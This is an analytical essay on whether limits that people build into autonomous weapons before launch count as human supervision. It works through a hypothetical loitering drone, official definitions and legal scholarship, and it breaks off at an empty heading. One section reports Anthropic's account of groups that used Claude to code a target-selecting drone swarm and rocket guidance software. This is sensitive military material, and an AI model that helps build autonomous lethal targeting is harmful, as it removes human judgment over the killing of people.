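# Whether built-in design limits amount to human supervision of autonomous weapons

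## What an autonomous weapon is and what the claim says

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but have not yet agreed on binding rules. The convention is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Anews reported that in November 2026 the treaty's parties gave their expert group two more years and did not decide what legal form its work would take.

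Much of the argument concerns how much human control the law requires and what counts as human control. Some lawyers, engineers and officials hold that people always have control, because people write a weapon's software and set its targets and where and when it can act. Others reply that limits fixed in advance are no substitute for a person who can observe an attack, judge it and stop it. The two sides often use the same words for different things, and a simple case helps to distinguish the meanings.

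### A drone with no radio link

In a hypothetical case, an officer prepares a small armed drone for launch. The officer marks a square of farmland on a map, sets the search time to 20 minutes and picks one class of vehicle, armoured personnel carriers, from a menu. The drone flies to the square, scans the ground with its camera and compares each object it finds with a stored description of a personnel carrier. If the match is close enough, it dives and explodes. If 20 minutes pass without a match, it disarms itself and lands. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can see the camera picture, approve the dive or call it off.

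The officer's choices are design limits. A design limit is a restriction that people set before launch, in software, hardware or mission settings, on what, where, when or how often a weapon may attack. The drone has one of each kind: the class of vehicle, the square, the time limit, and a warhead that works only once. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), lists similar limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

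Different people can set these limits without knowing one another. The officer chose where the drone could operate and for how long. An engineer, perhaps years earlier, decided how close a match has to be before the drone dives, and the officer may never have heard of that setting.

The stored description is the target profile, the sensor pattern or object class that the weapon treats as a target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not invent their own sets of targets, but match what their sensors pick up against a profile that their operators fixed beforehand. Profiles typically include heat, movement, shape and speed, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), so they describe how a target appears to a sensor. The drone can work only with descriptions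 that a camera and a heat sensor can check, such as "a warm box on tracks, about five metres long". Whether that box is an "enemy personnel carrier" depends partly on who owns it and what they use it for.

The officer therefore knows the class of target, the area and the latest time the drone could strike, but not which vehicle it will hit or whether it will hit one at all.

### Two official definitions

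The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

The UN expert group adopted its own wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under this wording, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and the technology that works with it, which together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

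Under both formulas, a weapon is autonomous if no person has to act between switching it on and the strike. The sophistication of its software makes no difference, and neither does the number of restrictions people programmed beforehand, so a drone with a hundred design limits can be just as autonomous as a drone with one.

The Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator can make that selection before launch and then do nothing more. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If the officer had seen three carriers parked beside a barn and sent the drone to destroy those three, the drone would have been semi-autonomous, with or without a radio. It was autonomous because she sent it to find whatever carriers might be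 in the square.

The UN group's chair drew the same distinction shortly before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations machine transcript of the meeting, he stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. If they set only a category, and the weapon works out which objects in it to attack, the weapon stays within the characterisation. The 2025 draft had stated more bluntly that a human operator's choice of target parameters does not exclude a system from the characterisation.

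Under either definition, the drone is autonomous even though an officer chose its target class, search area and time limit. The argument from design limits therefore has to be that a weapon can be autonomous and under human control at the same time. That is not a contradiction in terms. The UN group evidently agreed, since the same report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) noted.

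The word "capable" in the definition can make it unclear what counts as the weapon. The chair's recorded understanding was that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, this could include separate sensors and computers in a network merely because they can contribute to an attack, and that the combination that makes up "the weapon" may change with circumstances. This problem does not arise with a drone that carries everything in one airframe, but in a network it may be hard to say which limits are the weapon's, or who set them.

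The other word is "select". The officer chose a class of target and the drone chose a particular vehicle, so it is unclear which of them selected the target. Sari sets out two answers. If selection covers both steps, it is never fully automated, because a person did part of it. If it covers only the weapon's step, it is fully automated, but only because the definition leaves out the human part. Sari thinks that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that lawyers should look at how the work is divided between operator and machine. The drone's flight is the same under either answer, so the two differ only in how they define the word. The same is true of some, but by no means all, of the dispute about control.

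### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until she approves each attack. She is on the loop if the weapon can attack without her approval but she can veto an attack. She is out of the loop if she can neither approve nor veto attacks. Outlook India cautions that these terms are not universally agreed legal categories. How much control a person has also depends on how a force deploys the weapon and whether she can intervene before it strikes.

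The officer whose drone has no radio is out of the loop. If she had a live picture and a working abort button, she would be on the loop. The drone would still be autonomous under the US Department of Defense's definition, which expressly includes weapons that can attack without any action by the operator, even if the operator can override them.

"Supervised" normally refers to this arrangement. The Department defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. Because operators must be able to intervene before that damage occurs, an abort signal that reaches the drone after the dive would not qualify.

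In ordinary usage, too, supervising a weapon means observing it in operation, judging what it does and being able to change or stop it. A person who must approve every attack does more than supervise, because she makes the decisions herself, while a person who can neither see nor stop the weapon does less. The dispute is partly about whether this ordinary sense is too narrow.

### The law an attack has to satisfy

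International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and it places duties on people and states. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. The officer's drone must not hit a farmer's tractor. It also must not hit an armoured ambulance, even one built on the same hull as a personnel carrier, because the law protects medical vehicles.

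Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It may be lawful to destroy a personnel carrier alone in a field but unlawful to destroy it an hour later, when it is beside a crowded market.

Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians. One is to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari observes that this must come before any judgment of proportionality, since the proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives. At launch, the officer can verify that personnel carriers are generally military vehicles, but the particular one the drone will find may not have entered the square yet. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must complete verification before launch,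 but Sari argues that they cannot.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that design limits keep autonomous weapons under human control can mean at least three things:

1. (Weak reading) Human-made design limits bound every autonomous weapon's behaviour.
2. (Middle reading) Those limits keep the weapon's effects within what its users intended and the law allows.
3. (Strong reading) Those limits are themselves a form of human supervision.

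The weak reading is about every weapon, so one counterexample would be enough to refute it. A drone that rewrote its own target profile in flight, beyond any range of changes that people had fixed, would be a counterexample. A drone that struck a car well outside its square because jamming had given it a false position seems to be another, if "limits" means the settings that people chose. But if "limits" covers whatever the hardware and code physically permit, errors included, then nothing the drone could do would refute the weak reading, and the reading has very little content. It is then true of a landmine as well, because people decide where to bury a mine and how much weight sets it off.

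The middle reading is about results, and what the US Department of Defense calls "unintended engagements" count against it. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. They can happen because a weapon breaks its limits, or even when it stays within all of them. The Department's list of possible causes of failure covers both cases, since it includes coding errors and jamming as well as "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

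If the middle reading covers every attack, one such event would refute it. A defender would probably prefer the weaker claim that unintended engagements are rare enough to tolerate. The Department likewise aims to reduce their probability and consequences to "acceptable levels", and says explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Testing the weaker claim requires the rate of unintended engagements, ideally compared with the rate for soldiers or other weapons on the same task. An attack can also have exactly the effects intended and still be unlawful, as when an officer who wants to attack civilians chooses a target profile to suit.

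Accident rates do not settle whether the strong reading is true, because a closely supervised weapon may kill the wrong people and an unwatched one may hit only what it should. A better test is a case where every limit holds but circumstances change after launch, and the attack goes ahead although a person watching would have stopped it. If supervision includes noticing such changes and stopping the attack, the limits did not provide it. A defender would have to argue that the officer made the judgments that matter when she set the limits, or that the limits act on her behalf, and that this counts as supervision. Defending the strong reading therefore requires an argument about what supervision is for, as well as facts about weapons.

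Proving the weak reading therefore leaves the other two open. Suppose that in the ninth minute the drone finds a personnel carrier inside the square and destroys it, but the vehicle was an armoured ambulance whose markings the camera missed. The place, the time, the vehicle class and the number of attacks were all within the limits, so the weak reading holds. The middle reading fails, because nobody intended to hit an ambulance and the law forbids it. Now suppose the vehicle was an enemy carrier alone in a field. The weak and middle readings both hold, but the officer was no more able to see or stop the attack than before, so the success doesn't support the strong reading. Supervision also doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful. Even with a live picture and an abort button, the officer might look straight at the ambulance, mistake it for a carrier and let the attack proceed.

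The fact that people wrote the software supports only the weak reading. The middle reading also requires that the limits capture what people meant and what the law protects, and that the weapon stays within them. Official statements can be hard to match to a single reading. Before the UN group adopted its report, Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. A government could hold any of the three readings and make that statement.

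## The case that software control is human control

Türkiye's statement raises the question of why parameters that a person authorised earlier should count as human control. Tim McFarland's *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018) probably gives the most direct answer. It is a short post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not endorse the posts it publishes there. McFarland means one of the post's headings, "Autonomous control is human control", literally.

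### The argument in five steps

McFarland does not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer controls an autonomous weapon, and people write the software that the computer runs.
2. The software fixes how the weapon behaves, including whether and when it attacks. This is true even of software that learns, because people wrote the process by which it learns.
3. A computer cannot make decisions in the sense in which people do, so the decision to attack remains a human one. It may be no more than a decision to switch on a weapon that might then find something to attack.
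4. Choosing between an autonomous weapon and a manual one therefore means choosing between a human decision made live, during the attack, and a process that people specified earlier and a machine carries out.
5. Autonomous control is therefore human control, whether or not anyone can oversee the weapon or intervene.

If the drone with no radio link destroys a personnel carrier, then on this account the officer and the engineers together attacked it, and the drone only carried out their instructions. McFarland doesn't suggest that the drone would weigh the decision as a person would. He also accepts that the human decision may change in character. The officer makes a broad, almost policy-like choice about carriers in a square, and software that other people wrote selects the particular carrier.

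The last step now looks like the weak one, because the officer never decided that the drone should destroy this carrier at this moment, with whatever is beside it. Someone could agree with McFarland that machines never decide anything and still conclude that nobody decided to destroy this carrier.

McFarland's claim is more limited than people who cite the slogan may suppose. He writes that the software determines the weapon's behaviour "barring malfunctions", so by his account a malfunctioning weapon may be outside human control. He also distinguishes control from *meaningful* human control, a much-debated standard that requires people to know enough about an attack, and have enough power over it, to answer for it. He thinks meeting that standard means taking whatever human or technical measures will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. Forces should use autonomous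 weapons only to the extent that they "can be shown" to operate in a way that allows this, which will require a person in or on the loop in some cases but not others. He says that attackers' duties, which include cancelling or suspending an attack when circumstances change, may require a lot of direct human involvement.

A reader of the post asked how programmers could have control once a weapon had learned something they did not anticipate. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn, and test the learning code like any other code to make sure the weapon learned nothing unlawful. But he left open whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep the weapon within acceptable bounds. He also left open whether lawyers should review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself, and agreed that the answers could change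 the debate.

Another reader proposed treating human control and human oversight as separate subjects. That seems right, and McFarland's conclusion already depends on that distinction, because he says that control exists "independently of whether any human is in a position to oversee" the weapon. Since he is arguing that there can be control without supervision, anyone who cites him to show that design limits are themselves a form of supervision needs another premise.

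### Who answers for the attack

Responsibility is one candidate for that premise. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees with McFarland that these weapons do not decide anything and only execute targeting rules that people programmed. He argues that when one of them kills, the human who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target. He quotes with approval a passage saying that a machine is still following its programming even if nobody could have foreseen what it did. This is a very weak form of control, because few people would say that someone controls an outcome nobody could have foreseen, though they might well blame her for taking the risk.

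The lawyers' version of the argument is strongest on blame. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) began a reply to Human Rights Watch with Seneca's line that a sword is never a killer but a tool in the killer's hands. He complained that the organisation had blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons used unlawfully. In *“Out of the Loop”* (2013), he and Jeffrey Thurnher accepted that some conceivable autonomous weapons might fall into the first group. Using any others would be unlawful only if it broke the rules on conducting hostilities, which depends on the person who deploys them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and overlook how militaries develop and use such weapons.

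The law judges that person on what she knew. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, people must use a weapon lawfully given what they know when they deploy it. The post is answering the objection that nobody could program a weapon for every possible situation in war, which it says the law does not require. So if the officer had good grounds to believe that there were no ambulances in the square, she may have acted lawfully even though the drone hit one.

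All of this could be true even if nobody supervised the drone. Someone who lights a bonfire and goes to bed is responsible if it spreads, and people hold her responsible partly because she wasn't watching it. Similarly, a commander can be fully responsible for launching a weapon that nobody can see or stop. The extent of the commander's criminal liability is harder to determine. *The Combatant's Stance*, a law article that quotes Schmitt and Thurnher, treats the question of when a commander could be criminally liable for an autonomous weapon's violations as urgent.

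### Hughes's layers of control

The officer is only one of the people whose decisions shape the drone's flight. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis in law, sorts them into four "layers of control":

- Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons, and under which laws and policies.
- Weapons reviewers examine a new weapon before a force adopts it, and approve it only for uses in which they foresee nothing unlawful.
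- Developers decide which features the weapon treats as signs of a target. Hughes bases this layer on McFarland's argument.
- Commanders and operators choose the targets, time, place and munitions for a mission.

Hughes pictures the layers as concentric circles, each narrowing what the weapon can do. He compares these limits to the satellite positioning that keeps golf carts on the paths, so that joyriders cannot drive them over the greens. If everyone in every layer applies the law correctly, the weapon should have only lawful options left. Hughes does not think machines can make all the judgments the law requires, so he reserves some tasks for people. He expects people to play a significant part in using these weapons for the foreseeable future.

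He argues that developers influence learning systems less directly, but still choose the learning algorithm and what it may learn. They should also make sure that the weapon cannot rewrite the parts of its code on which legal compliance depends.

The scheme helps identify who made a mistake. If the drone hits an ambulance, the fault might lie with a reviewer who approved it for roads that ambulances use, or with a developer whose target profile ignored medical markings. But whether the layers keep a weapon lawful depends on whether they prevent such mistakes. Hughes himself warns that target criteria can oversimplify, citing Heller's finding that only five of the 14 criteria the United States used to select people for targeted killing were lawful.

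The scheme gives less support to the strong reading. The developer finished work first, the reviewer finished before the force bought the drone, and the officer finished at launch. Each of them restricted the drone, but none of them can see the ambulance. A fifth or sixth layer of the same kind would restrict the drone further, but the people behind it could not see the ambulance either. Hughes also notes that an autonomous weapon may sometimes stay in contact, and that being able to recall it would then give the commander "greater control". If so, live intervention adds control that restrictions set beforehand do not provide.

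### Deciding in advance

Some writers accept that nobody will be watching the weapon and ask whether a person could make the judgments beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, starts from the problem that some autonomous systems act faster than people can follow, while others, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols, do so little for so long that anyone watching stops paying attention.

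Devitt is a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and she borrows a model from medicine. In an advance care directive, patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would do something similar for a weapon that is out of contact. A commander would rehearse missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow fast operations down and speed slow ones up until a person could follow them. The commander would then sign a document that sets out, among other things:

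- the missions and conditions for which the weapon is authorised;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions;
- the records the weapon must keep for later review.

Devitt calls the result command, and thinks that command can secure responsibility without constant direct control.

This requires much more of people than writing the software does. A patient's directive may be invalid if doctors gave her misleading or insufficient information. Likewise, Devitt argues, a commander who signs with only partial information does not act autonomously enough to be morally responsible. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published under her later surname, Conroy (2024) adds that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to vouch for it once they can no longer intervene. An officer who had never heard of the setting for how close a match must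 be to trigger the dive would probably not meet that requirement.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. She reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and the possibilities are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. She answers that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for. She argues that a weapon should have a directive if it is justified, but doesn't claim that any particular weapon is.

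Another difference counts against the analogy. Doctors and relatives carry out a patient's directive at the bedside, where they can notice that the situation is not the one she had in mind. Nobody is in that position with the drone. Devitt's own comparison with traditional command shows this gap. She takes eight functions of command from the historian Martin van Creveld, the last of which is monitoring how subordinates carry out their orders. Under an advance control directive, people monitor simulated missions beforehand, and once communications resume, the weapon sends back a record of what it did. The simulations and the record are both valuable, but neither would let the commander stop an attack.

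Armed forces already give people standing permission to shoot, and Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a US think tank, argues in The Blaze (2026) that the same system would suit autonomous weapons. Air defence units work under one of three orders:

| Order | What the unit may attack |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order |
| Weapons tight | Only targets it has positively identified as hostile |
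| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly |

A soldier under a "weapons free" order does not ask permission for each shot. Thibeau argues that the controlling judgment is the commander's choice of order, and that a commander who chose "weapons free" for an autonomous weapon would be just as responsible for the consequences. Thibeau would allow "tight" or "free" for attacks on warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, where he expects little civilian traffic. In the centre of Tehran he would require "hold", with a person authorising each attack.

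This seems a sensible way to assign responsibility, and soldiers already know the vocabulary. It is weaker as evidence that limits can replace supervision. A gun crew under "weapons free" can see that the aircraft ahead is an airliner and hold fire, even though the order permits them to shoot, and their commander can change the order by radio. The drone can do only what its target profile allows, and the officer can't change anything once it has taken off. The human system works partly because the people who receive the order keep exercising judgment. Thibeau seems to see this too, since in his treatment of Tehran he puts a person back in the loop where it is hard to tell fighters from civilians.

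### When an AI writes the code

It is no longer safe to assume that humans write a weapon's software, as McFarland did in 2018 with the words "of course". The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (September 2026) described a group that had used Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, to program a swarm of attack drones. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of these details, Anthropic judged that the developers were a small freelance team based in Russia and not a state body. They called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim", and used Anthropic's coding tool to write and test code and save it directly into their project files.

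The software included a small language model on board each drone to control whether the drone attacked, observed or returned to base. According to Anthropic, this model could select targets, including from a class labelled "person", and issue the command to detonate with no human in the loop. The team trained a separate image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". They ran the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026) says it is unclear whether they tested it in the field.

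A cell in northern Yemen handed more of its work to AI, though that work was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles, not choosing targets. Anthropic reports that the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

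Taken literally, McFarland's first premise therefore fails for weapons like these, but a defender can repair it fairly easily. Claude is itself a computer program, so if computers never decide anything, Claude was just another tool the developers used. People wanted the swarm, picked the footage and loaded the code onto the boards. The repaired premise would be that people *commission* the software, and the weak reading could then still hold.

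The repair makes the argument less persuasive, however, because much of its original appeal came from the idea that the weapon follows a decision process that people defined. Learned models already fit that idea less well, since developers set up the training but may not be able to predict exactly how the resulting classifier will behave. With AI-written code, a person may specify only the goal, while the AI works out the steps and perhaps the thresholds. If another AI then reviews the code, no person may ever have read the rule by which the weapon attacks, and it is hard to call that rule an earlier human decision.

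A defender could fairly reply that authorship never mattered much, since the officer didn't write the drone's code either and had to rely on other people's tests. But the defense then depends entirely on McFarland's condition that someone can show the weapon to work lawfully. Hughes's reviewers also become more important, and Anthropic's account of the freelance team mentions nobody in that role.

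### The landmine test

A landmine is a good test of the argument because it too acts within limits that people set, which in some mines include a timer that disarms them. A mine may contain no software, but McFarland's reasoning would apply equally to a spring that gives way under a certain load. The spring also carries out a process that people specified earlier, and nobody thinks it makes decisions.

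Heller quotes an opponent, Armin Krishnan, who saw a difference between killer robots and mines. Krishnan found killer robots scary because they could make life-and-death decisions in place of a human, not because they might be more dangerous than mines. Heller denies that autonomous weapons have this ability. If he is right, the difference that worried Krishnan doesn't exist, because neither the drone nor the mine makes such decisions.

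Mines are a serious problem for the strong reading, but not for the weak one, which was always true of them. If limits set in advance are a form of supervision, then a mine still lying in a field 20 years after the army left is under human supervision. It is hard to think of any weapon that wouldn't be, so a rule requiring supervision would forbid nothing. There would also be no way to distinguish a mine set off by a footstep from one that a soldier sets off by wire while watching the road.

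If engineers gave the mine a sensor that responded only to tracked vehicles and a timer that disarmed it after 20 minutes, it would be far more discriminating and much less likely to kill a farmer, but nobody would be any better able to see what was coming down the road. This counts against a possible defense of the drone, that its limits are so much finer than the mine's that they deserve a different name.

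The more promising reply is to ask whether control is adequate rather than whether it exists. McFarland told a reader that people should judge control by the combined effect of all the measures they apply to the weapon, including live commands and software. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, likewise says that the key issue is whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this approach, the mine is under human control, but that control is often badly inadequate because a pressure plate can't tell a soldier from a child. Control over a drone that hunts personnel carriers over empty farmland might be adequate.

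This is a good reply, and it explains what is wrong with the mine better than calling it "uncontrolled" does. It also shifts the subject from supervision to results, and so from the strong reading to the middle one. McFarland's argument supports the weak reading if malfunctions are set aside and "commission" replaces "write". Under his condition, people have to show that the middle reading holds for each weapon and each use. He doesn't support the strong reading, because he describes limits as a way to have control when nobody is supervising.

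Defenders may not need the strong reading. Hughes rejects a requirement of live human involvement partly because of artillery. A crew that fires beyond visual range may not know what is happening at the target and cannot call the shell back, yet such attacks can be legal. An important difference from the drone is that the crew chose where to aim the shell, while the officer did not choose the vehicle. Even so, the law permits some attacks that nobody can supervise once they have begun. A defender could therefore concede that nobody supervises the drone, and argue that the officer may launch it anyway if her limits are good enough.

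## The case that a built-in limit is not supervision

Critics can accept that the officer's limits are good and still object to the launch. Supervising the drone would mean observing, judging and being able to intervene, but her limits stay as she set them no matter what drives into the square after launch.

A built-in limit can be more sophisticated than a square on a map, but it is still a rule that somebody wrote for a danger they had thought of. Engineers could, for example, program the drone to look for a red cross and break off its dive if it found one. A defender might answer that the drone would then sense something, classify it and stop, much as a human supervisor observes, judges and intervenes. The abort rule would be useful, but it relies on the same camera that made the ambulance look like a personnel carrier. If mud covers the cross, the target profile and the abort rule fail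 together. A person watching could notice things that no rule mentions, such as people carrying stretchers towards the vehicle. If an automatic abort counts as supervision, then one part of the weapon's software is supervising another, which is what the critics objected to.

### Control over each attack

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) looks back on more than a decade of work on what happens when people lose meaningful control over the use of force. The organisation set out its general case in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The memorandum argues that people should control individual attacks and not only overall operations.

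It gives moral, legal and practical reasons. Killing someone calls for what it terms prudential judgment, the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The law often calls for this ability too, since whether a person is a lawful target may depend on their tone of voice or how they are standing, and commanders have to weigh civilian harm case by case. Finally, courts need somebody to hold responsible. On this view, the trouble with a design limit is that the officer can apply a broad principle when she sets it, but the particular situation doesn't exist yet.

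Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the argument to policing. The accompanying press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), lists the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy among those at risk. *A Hazard to Human Rights* describes autonomous weapons as selecting targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. A defender of design limits would object that a target profile is a human input, though it specifies only the class of target.

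### What human control is for

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give human control three functions. It should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. It should make accountability possible when an attack breaks the law. And it should ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

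They then rank five ways of dividing the work, from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve before it attacks.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at the planning or activation stage.

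The drone with no radio is at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini want levels 1 and 2 to be the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them. They would accept level 4 for defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, but they regard level 5 as generally incompatible with meaningful human control. They therefore reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. That approach may work for targets that planners already know and can map. They argue that when a weapon searches for targets, the state still owes civilians a duty of care, but its agents can no longer affect what happens.

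They allow one exception, for a limit so tight in space and time that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. They count it as level 1 when someone fires a salvo of missiles at a specific line of tanks and the missiles only settle which tank each will hit. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. The operator must be fairly sure that there are targets in the box, because the missile can't wait for them, but the missile still finds its own. They call this a borderline case and would not exempt it. They add that the Royal Air Force asked in 2007 for a modified Brimstone that let people select the target by laser, because the earlier version, which worked only autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. So at least one air force judged a kill box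 inadequate for one campaign, although that doesn't show it would be inadequate everywhere.

The exception makes the disagreement partly one of degree. If the officer had just seen three carriers beside a barn, and had cut the square to the barnyard and the time to 40 seconds, Amoroso and Tamburrini might well accept that she had chosen the targets. But even then she could not intervene if an ambulance pulled in after 20 seconds.

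### Limits as a fail-safe

A design limit can serve partly as a fail-safe. Suppose a fault makes the drone treat every tractor as a personnel carrier. The timer will still end the flight after 20 minutes, and with a single warhead the drone can destroy only one tractor. Both limits help because neither depends on the camera. Engineers have good reason to like such safeguards, which also don't depend on a person staying alert.

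A timer can't recognise that a target is a tractor. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to trick a learned system. These tests have produced strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily detect. Designers can't write an abort rule for a mistake they haven't imagined. A limit can reduce the damage from such a mistake, but only a person who notices it in time can prevent it.

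### Whether anyone decided

It is harder to say whether a limit can keep a moral agent in charge of decisions about life. The officer is a moral agent, and she did decide to accept that whoever was inside a personnel carrier in that square might die. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say this isn't enough, because the crew had no chance to appeal to the humanity of the person attacking them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the related argument that ethical killing requires a direct link between the attacker's intent and the outcome. A person who doesn't know which target the weapon will attack, where, or when, has arguably not applied her intent to that attack. Heller rejects this argument, replying that armed forces have fought without such knowledge for decades with little ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine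 in range once a helicopter has dropped it. Soldiers also use "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone shoots back.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that programming a weapon beforehand is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They consider the torpedo a poor comparison because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to identify targets from much broader sets of parameters. They also argue that a soldier conducting reconnaissance by fire, though he doesn't know who is in the treeline, still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one.

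That last point doesn't quite separate the two cases, since the officer understands this as well as any soldier does. A more important difference seems to be that the soldier, like the gun crew under a "weapons free" order, is still there and can stop shooting. The torpedo is a better precedent for the drone, and it is closer than the artillery shell because it finds its own target. But a weapon under the sea is much less likely to encounter something it must not attack, such as an ambulance.

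### Why obeying the law might not be enough

Most of these objections would lose force if machines made fewer mistakes than people. In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise one that does not depend on how often machines err. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers do. They still see strong reasons to object, because the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to.

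The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell clearly saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He was allowed to shoot but did not, partly because of the trousers, whereas an autonomous weapon whose target profile included enemy soldiers would have fired. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories of "naked soldiers" whom an enemy spared but could lawfully have killed.

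Shany and Shereshevsky rest their case on human choice rather than on machines' lack of compassion, because they know the standard reply that soldiers can also be angry and cruel. While a person controls the weapon, she may hold back out of pity, on principle, or on a whim she couldn't explain, so nobody's death is certain until she acts. They think this possibility of restraint is part of human dignity, both for the soldier who might hold fire and for the enemy who can hope that she will. Without it, they fear that armies would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

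That fear seems exaggerated. The officer used far less force than the law allowed when she picked one class of vehicle, one square and one warhead. She could have shown more mercy by telling the drone to ignore any vehicle that wasn't moving. She can easily write restraint into a limit if she thinks of it beforehand. But she can't spare a particular crew because of something she sees, and here the argument from choice is much stronger. This also bears on the strong reading, because a limit only specifies which attacks she was willing to permit and doesn't let her decide, as a supervisor can, that one of them should not happen.

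Shany and Shereshevsky concede that other considerations could outweigh their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also concede that engineers might one day build weapons that imitate human restraint, which would weaken the part of the argument based on the law's permissive structure. They are less sure how this would affect the part about choice, because the weapons would still be following a script when they showed mercy. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

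A defender of limits could also object that the article's definitions decide too much of the question. It defines meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack, which explicitly excludes design and deployment, though it acknowledges that others define the term more broadly. The article therefore gives a reason to care about a kind of control that design limits can't provide, but doesn't prove that such limits are not a form of control. Its legal claims are also cautious. It finds no explicit requirement of human control in the law of armed conflict and suggests that the right to life in human rights law is a better foundation, but describes it as uncertain whether states will accept this.

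### Heller's case against the human supervisor

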